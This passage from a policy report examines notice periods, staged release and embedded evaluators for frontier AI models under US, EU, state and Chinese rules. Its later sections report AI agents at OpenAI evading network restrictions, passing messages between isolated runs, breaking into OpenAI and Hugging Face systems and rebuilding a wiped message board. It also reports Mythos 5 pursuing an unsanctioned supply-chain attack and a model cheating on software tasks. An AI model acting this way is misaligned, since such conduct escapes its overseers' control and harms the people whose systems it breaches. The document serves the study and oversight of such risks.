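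A waiting period modelled on Hart-Scott-Rodino relies less on the science, because officials only have to decide whether they have found a good enough reason to intervene. The FTC can ask a court to stop a merger, but neither AISI nor CAISI has a similar power over a model's release. Unless they gain one, a developer could wait out the period and release the model the next day, whatever the evaluators had found.

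## What notice must AI developers give before a release?

Neither the United States nor the European Union makes AI developers delay a release until officials finish examining the model. Their rules mostly require documents. The US government also asks for early access to some models, though developers can in theory refuse. Chinese companies need their regulator's clearance before they open a chatbot or similar service to the public.

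The table compares the main rules as of December 2026, plus New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Several apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, counted in arithmetic operations.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer provides | When | Must release wait for officials? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (voluntary) | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | No | None |
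| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training above 10^25 operations | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that the model will | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A signatory puts a model with "systemic risk" on the EU market | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | No | None under the Code, but the Act's fines cover the underlying duties |
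| California, SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model trained above 10^26 operations | A public transparency report | At or before release | No | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Release of a frontier model | Published safety information | At or before release | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI measures | A public service that could influence opinion | A security assessment and a filing | Before public launch, with no fixed period | Yes, in practice | Orders to correct faults, or suspension |

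### The US order of 2 June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI in May but pulled it hours before the ceremony. He worried that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

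The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* required agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether an unfinished model will be covered, give the government access, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

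Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though many accounts describe it as a period before public release. The public may have to wait longer, since selected companies could use the model for several weeks first. The order doesn't specify how long that stage lasts. It also sets no minimum for the government's access period, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply.

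A full 30 days would be long by the standards of AI testing. Any 30-day period contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which just meets the EU Code's benchmark of 20 business days. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted contain only ten weekdays. But the order gives this time to the US government and none of it to AISI, METR or Apollo Research. It also covers models based only on their cyber ability, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

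### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the cyber test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

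Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

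Testers learn more about what customers will get if they see a nearly finished model, as METR's experience with an early version of GPT-4.5 suggests. But by then the developer has less time to change the model and probably has a launch date to meet.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which a government can never recall, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A voluntary American process was unlikely to reach Chinese developers anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, referring to two Chinese models. The US government could restrict their use in America by other means, such as trade blacklists. The exclusion makes less sense for American open-weight developers, who could cooperate as easily as their closed rivals. Officials told companies they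 were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

It is also unclear who the trusted partners are. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). That question became urgent for Britain a month later, when AISI lost its early access.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the US government's AI evaluation framework. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the 132 pages it received in September revealed very little about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government had agreed that month to produce records but then declined to hand over the key ones.

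### Is it licensing in practice?

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but critics on the left and right think the government created one anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Ten days after the order, officials used export controls to remove Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone as planned. On 8 July the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" for the broad launch.

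Conner works for a left-leaning think tank. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of preapproval. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare, asked among other things whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

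In an ordinary licensing system, releasing a product without permission is illegal, whereas OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 on the day it had planned. But it had just seen the government take a rival's product off the market, so refusing the request would have been a serious risk. The order's critics are therefore right about the pressure on developers.

The two June cases are weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist until August, but they show what officials were willing to do without it. Since then, secrecy has made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer that delays a launch is fixing a fault, waiting for computing capacity or doing what officials asked.

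Developers may have other reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order has no penalty for staying out. But a company that stays out might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Such incentives are common in voluntary programmes and would not amount to licensing unless backed by the threat of export controls.

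An informal system can also leave a developer with fewer protections than a licensing law would. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. A developer that thinks officials have misjudged its model has no specified way to appeal.

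### The European Union hears early but learns late

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The developer can argue in the same notice that its model should not be classified as a systemic risk, and the Commission can classify an unreported model itself if it learns of one.

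Because companies reserve computing power well before they train a large model, they often know before training starts that they will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* shows that the Act's drafters relied on this. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release. But at that point the developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and a model still in training cannot be tested for the abilities that would worry officials.

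The detailed information comes much later, through the voluntary Code of Practice. Its final version appeared in July 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For each model with systemic risk, signatories send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, how the developer assessed the risks and what the developer did about them (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

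The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers to give the AI Office the report by the time they release the model. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days more if it promptly sends an interim version explaining why it went ahead, so officials could receive the full report three weeks after the release. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, summarises the report as due before the model goes on the market, which is slightly stricter than the Code. The Code also promises to keep the report's contents confidential.

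EU law requires developers to evaluate a model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, before they first put it on the EU market. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that they can use their own staff or outside testers. A developer that skips this evaluation breaks the law, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to check the results before releasing the model.

The AI Office gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores it risks a fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The recall power is stronger than any power AISI has, but officials will mostly use it on models that already have users.

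Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Article 52*, updated to 27 July, shows that the two-week deadline remains. The Act also still covers open-weight models with systemic risk, unlike the American framework.

The European rules require the model report when a model reaches the EU market, so a developer that first offers a model only to American customers can probably submit it later. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, European officials might have received only a notice of its size.

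### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

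SB 53 does not require outside testing or set a minimum period for it. A developer can publish all the required information on the day of release, so the law gives outsiders no time to test the model beforehand. But it makes skipping outside testing quietly harder. If an evaluator had only three days, the developer has some reason to say so, because it may face a penalty for a misleading report.

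Large developers in California also have to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, whether or not they release those models to the public. Officials could learn from these summaries about a dangerous model that a company has kept for its own staff, but the summaries come from the developer, and the office does not get access to the model.

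In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made it less strict and much closer to California's law. The final act relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

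The maximum fines in both states are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. A $1 million fine would cost such a company much less than a week's delay. The laws probably work more through publicity and the threat of lawsuits over false statements, but they are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

### China makes companies wait

Since August 2023, China has required clearance for public generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category officials interpret broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The company tests its own model and files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials there can run their own tests before passing the application to the national office.

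A 2024 technical standard, for example, required companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When they drew 1,000 of these at random, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

Public evidence on delays is thin, but it suggests that clearance can take months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Baidu was also improving the product during those five months, so the regulator did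 not cause all of the delay.

Chinese companies have still launched many services under this system. The regulator had registered 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Chinese developers have also kept releasing open-weight models only months behind the leading American ones. An industry can therefore grow fast under a waiting requirement, at least where officials mostly know what they are looking for.

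Chinese officials look mainly for forbidden content (including political content), discrimination, and violations of people's rights. A test with an agreed list of unacceptable answers is much easier to run on a schedule than a search for unknown hacking skills. China's experience shows that a government can make AI companies wait, but it provides little evidence of how many dangerous abilities testers would find during the wait. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, including those used only internally or abroad.

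### Proposals for mandatory testing

Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested in the spring of 2026 that the government should vet models "just like an FDA drug". The signed order did not go that far. Just Security's article argues that the order's classified test could become the basis of a mandatory system, because such a system needs a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

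Dario Amodei's June 2026 proposal for mandatory outside testing follows the example of aviation. Before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to convince the regulator that the design is safe. A rule that followed aviation closely would put the burden of proof on the AI developer, and an unclear test result would keep a model off the market.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, put much more of the burden on the government. According to The Next Web, officials could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already in Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

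A court standard that high would be hard to meet when evaluators have little time, because a judge could hardly conclude from reports as incomplete as those on GPT-6 Astra that a catastrophe was imminent. An unfinished evaluation would therefore favour release under Anthropic's draft as reported, but delay under a strict version of the aviation model.

Congress has so far focused on disclosure and audits, as in the FRONTIER Act. De Mooy describes a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that adds security testing and applies above 10^26 training operations. She warns that computing power is only a screening tool, because additional training that takes little compute can give a model new abilities without crossing the threshold.

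De Mooy proposes a review with a fixed maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. Officials would have to choose from a short list of decisions, such as release with conditions or a limited delay to gather more evidence, and explain their choice in writing. This is close to how American merger review works. The time limit would give evaluators a known period to work in and prevent a slow agency from holding a model indefinitely.

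Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, including an open-weight one, in place of the improvised use of export controls. The power would be subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. It would not by itself give evaluators more time before a release.

### Politics, secrecy, delay and foreign rivals

A government that can hold back a model can use that power for other purposes. Conner imagines an administration making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or favouring a company in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that officials could demand that a company explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The institute prefers voluntary testing by CAISI in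 the weeks before release.

These examples are hypothetical, but the administration had fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models before ordering Fable 5 withdrawn. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider preference for governing by executive discretion rather than ordinary rules. Voluntary testing would not necessarily remove this danger, because officials could still threaten a company that declined. A law with narrow grounds for intervention and a right of appeal would offer better protection. It would also slow officials down in a real emergency, so it would need a short-term power of the kind Conner suggests.

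Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will not learn which companies are covered, what criteria officials use or who gets early access. Smaller developers also have a commercial complaint, because a company that knows the rules can plan around them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. A coalition from the left and right has asked the government to publish the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

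Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its exact cyber tests, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills officials considered most useful. But this does not justify hiding the whole procedure. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long reviews took and how they ended.

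Delaying a model that could help people repair software or do research harms them, and customers would bear much of that harm. If the limits on employees' access that Axios describes apply to the developer's own staff, a review could also interrupt the company's research as well as its sales. A rule that let staff keep using the model under supervision would disrupt less, but it would leave the risks of internal use in place.

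The objection that seems to have mattered most to President Trump is the possible benefit to foreign rivals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on frontier models could hand Chinese companies a victory. Excluding open models makes the problem worse, since many of the best ones are Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

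AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber ability roughly indicates the size of that boost. If the best open models are four to seven months behind the closed ones, delaying every American closed model by a month would remove about 14% to 25% of the lead that customers see. That loss is significant, but it would not grow with each release as long as reviews ran in parallel and did not slow research. A 90-day review would remove about 40% to 75% of the lead.

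Developers from different countries can also face the same rule. The EU applies its duties to any company that puts a model on its market, and China's domestic services go through the regulator before launch. The United States could require a review of any closed model sold to Americans, wherever its developer was based. But a US notice period would achieve little for model weights that people can download from abroad, unless the developer's own government took part.

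## Do staged release and continuous access give evaluators more time?

A developer that waits for a review before launch loses weeks of sales. Staged release reduces this loss by opening a model to a few customers first and to larger groups later, with a chance to stop between stages. Continuous access lets evaluators start earlier, while the developer is still training the model.

### How staged release works

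OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019, when it published a small version of its text generator GPT-2 and held back the full one because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped after any stage, but it could not have taken back a version it had already released, because anyone could download it.

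The developer of a closed model can do both. A typical sequence looks like this:

| Stage | Who gets the model | What the developer watches | What should stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Some of the developer's staff | Dangerous abilities, agents that exceed their instructions | A dangerous ability with no working safeguard |
| Trusted partners | Tens of vetted organisations | Results on real systems, leaked or misused access | Serious flaws that nobody has repaired, or a partner that abuses its access |
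| Wider access | Hundreds of approved customers | Jailbreaks, false alarms, unexpected uses | A jailbreak that exposes the dangerous ability |
| General release | Anyone | Misuse on a large scale | Any of these, if the next stage would be to publish the weights |

The last column matters most because a preview is little more than an early launch for favoured customers unless the developer decides in advance which results would stop the next stage.

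Staged release gives evaluators a second period to test a model, between its limited release to partners and its general release. Suppose evaluators receive the model ten days before the first partners do, and the partners have it for 30 days before the public. The evaluators then have 40 days in total before general release. If a flaw takes 20 days of testing to find on average, they have a 39% chance of finding it before limited release and an 86% chance of finding it before general release. But the extra time helps only if they keep testing during the limited release, and if the developer would still postpone the general release over a flaw found on day 35.

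### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The first stage of Claude Mythos Preview's release was Project Glasswing, which began with 12 companies in April 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, a newer model from the same family, about two months later.

In that time people found flaws much faster than they could fix them, and by late May open-source maintainers had patched only about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If the stage was meant to let defenders go first, this was a reason to extend it. Anthropic still launched Fable 5 about two weeks later, relying on its classifiers to block hacking requests. The company had already decided that a public version needed safeguards, so the partners' results probably supported that decision more than they caused it.

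The objections to the South Korean telecoms company showed that vetting partners was difficult, but Anthropic could cut that company off without affecting the other partners, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

### GPT-5.6's twelve-day preview

On 26 June OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a "small group of trusted partners" and postponed the wider release at the US government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* links the request to cybersecurity worries like those behind the withdrawal of Fable 5 two weeks earlier. The preview covered all three models in the series, Sol, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI said that only Sol, the largest, was more capable than its previous releases.

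The administration cleared the broad launch on 8 July, twelve days into the preview. Only eight of those days were weekdays, so even an evaluator that started on the first day would have had less than half of the EU's benchmark of 20 business days.

It is hard to tell what officials learned from the wait, because the Center for AI Safety describes no test that GPT-5.6 had to pass and no finding from the preview that changed the models. It reports that METR caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, and the broad launch went ahead.

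OpenAI complied but called the preview a "short-term step" towards broader access, and said it did not think this kind of government process should become the long-term default. It wanted a repeatable procedure for later models. Without one, developers can't plan for the delay and evaluators can't prepare tests to run during it.

### Partners, expectations and rivals

Early partners can become a group with an interest in keeping a model available. A security company that has built its work around Mythos would lose more from a withdrawal than someone who tried Fable 5 for an afternoon. When the government relaxed its ban, selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back five days before the public got Fable 5. Many of those organisations defend important systems, which gave officials a good reason to restore their access first, so the order does not show that the partners lobbied for it.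 Partners may also have mixed feelings about a general release, because it would give their competitors the same tool.

A preview also leads people to expect a launch. Once OpenAI had described its preview as a step towards broader access, cancelling the release would have disappointed customers and alarmed investors. A developer could reduce this pressure to launch by announcing the conditions for the next stage along with the preview, so that customers know the launch might not happen.

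The choice of partners can be political, as when the White House helps decide who gets models early. It can also exclude evaluators. Selected American organisations received Claude Mythos 5.1 in September but Britain's AISI did not, so staged release gave some customers more time with the model than the safety institute had. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that reviews of frontier AI would be left to Washington alone.

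A long preview is less useful if attackers can soon get the same abilities elsewhere. By early July, about three months after Glasswing began, the Chinese security company 360 had announced an AI tool with hacking abilities equivalent to those of Mythos, according to the Center for AI Safety. But limiting access to a small group of partners makes a model harder to copy. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges, and a developer would find traffic on that scale much easier to spot among a hundred known customers than among millions.

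Partners can help evaluators too. Amazon reported the bypass in Fable 5 despite its large investment in Anthropic, but its researchers found it only after the general release. A few weeks of preview for companies with strong security teams might have produced the same report before the public started using the model.

### Harm before release

Staged release still treats giving outsiders the model as the main danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues against this. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while still inside the company if thieves steal it, employees misuse it, or it pursues aims nobody gave it.

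Taking a model offline ends the risk from customers using it, but the company still holds a model that someone could steal. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, secure the weights early, and disclose more about unreleased models. It still thought pre-deployment testing was probably necessary, but not sufficient.

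Events at OpenAI in 2026 made the argument much stronger. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that when OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had used, the agents made a new board within days of the tests restarting.

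Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in a post that Axios quoted in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. It added that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

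AISI also took the view in October that serious risks now arise during development, and it had direct experience of such risks. On 23 October it published an investigation into its own incident, in which Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, to explain why the model had done so. Longer testing also gives evaluators more time to cause an accident, so it needs better containment.

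General release matters because it gives a model to criminals and careless users the developer doesn't know, and within weeks it can create a group of users who would oppose withdrawing the model. Hobbhahn's argument goes too far if it means that release hardly matters. An earlier checkpoint also would not have helped much with the dispute over Fable 5, which was about outsiders getting past its safeguards. But a rule that applies only once a release is planned can miss a company's most dangerous model.

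That possibility became more pressing on 24 November, when Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some thought training should stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

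A company may come to depend on a model it never releases, even though no customers can lobby to keep it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps about 80%. A developer that relied on an internal model to build its successor would have a strong reason not to switch the model off, and few outsiders would know that it faced that decision.

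### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to continuous access in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), promising "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same.

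Amodei said outsiders needed to be inside the company because, although its published risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who can ask an engineer about a strange result, or open the file that a report summarised, depends less on that choice.

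Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership on 18 September with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards. Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). In October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

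METR's company-wide assessments earlier in the year were a smaller version of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The four-week period was not tied to any company's launch date.

OpenAI took longer and promised less when it signed agreements on 16 November with four private groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose researchers study the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement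 learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a problem in another run would fall outside the assessment.

None of the evaluators named in these announcements is a government safety institute. AISI may still receive models early through its own arrangements, as it did before September, but the deepest new access has gone to private groups. A government that relied on these groups would see their conclusions only after the developer had removed what it considered secret.

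### What eleven weeks inside Anthropic produced

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny estimates that it took about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews with employees, or nearly 140 person-days in total. A team with three days to test a model, as AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, would need about 46 people to do as much work.

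METR used the time to study how much AI is speeding up AI research, which evaluators can hardly learn from testing a finished model. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. One measure based on benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

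In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set.

Access to documents mattered here at least as much as extra days. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said a higher true figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private version.

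METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. METR may have shared its concerns with the company much earlier, but the public could not have used them to question that launch. Continuous access lets evaluators begin sooner, but it does not ensure that they finish before the next model is released unless someone sets a deadline for their conclusions or delays the release until the evaluation is complete.

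### Can an evaluator inside a company stay independent?

An embedded evaluator depends on the company for workspace, system access and staff who are willing to answer questions. Being paid by the company adds to that dependence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no money for its assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Accenture, however, is a commercial partner. Anthropic concedes that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. At OpenAI, Goodfire's findings will go mainly to the company's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

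Control over publication has caused the sharpest disagreement. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after promising evaluators a free hand. They feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. If that ban covered whole organisations, METR could no longer work with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

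The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the cuts removed information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable worry in a report about how to build AI faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

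Apollo's terms with OpenAI include a similar safeguard. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so. The restriction on what employees say protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of working on site.

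Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow. In November, Amodei went beyond company promises and proposed a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Unlike a voluntary commitment, a legal duty would keep a company from ending the evaluators' access after a bad report.

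Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison with bank supervisors makes the current plans look stronger than they are. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor, who can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Embedded evaluators have a supervisor's access but none of these powers. They propose paying evaluators from a common fund and giving an outsider authority to stop a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. This arrangement would start as a contract and later become law.

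Such powers would also have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely to someone who can halt their project, and companies would have more reason to resist letting that person in. Whoever holds the powers may also not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

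### Time to build and time to check

Even with staged release or embedded evaluators, the public would not know whether testing was keeping up. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish two figures for every new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope it had fixed in advance. They call the second figure time to check rather than time to understand, because a review can end on schedule and still leave much unexplained.

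Reviews can fall further behind with each new model. Suppose a company has a new generation ready every three months and one team needs four months to review each. The team finishes reviewing the first model four months after it is ready, but the delay grows to five months for the second, six for the third and seven for the fourth. If the company paid for enough teams to work in parallel, the delay would stay at four months, but each successor would still be ready before anyone had finished reviewing the model it replaced. The paper calls the unresolved findings carried from one generation to the next "review debt".

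In OpenAI's incident, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, even though they were employees with full access. This one measured delay, about two months, is roughly three times the 19 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and its two smaller variants.

The figures would be easy to misread, because a short review may be careless or may reflect good tools, and an adequate check may take as long as training did or longer. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each developer to state in advance what reviewers must complete before the next major step, such as a set of evaluations or the investigation of any serious incident. A missed condition would be a more reliable sign of trouble than the ratio between review time and training time.

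Developers could also manipulate the figures by starting the first clock late or defining the review narrowly. The paper proposes that an outside supervisor eventually keep both clocks, with the raw logs as evidence. Until such a supervisor exists, a developer could keep the clocks itself and publish its definitions with the results, without revealing how its models work or waiting for its rivals to agree.

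## When is it worth delaying a release?

Delaying a release is worthwhile only when the harm it prevents is larger than the benefit it postpones, so publishing how long reviews take would not settle whether customers should wait for them. If nine models in ten are sound, a rule that holds back all ten makes the users of those nine wait without preventing any harm. Whether the delay is still worthwhile depends on how people find out about harm and whether anyone can undo a release afterwards.

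### The case for early release

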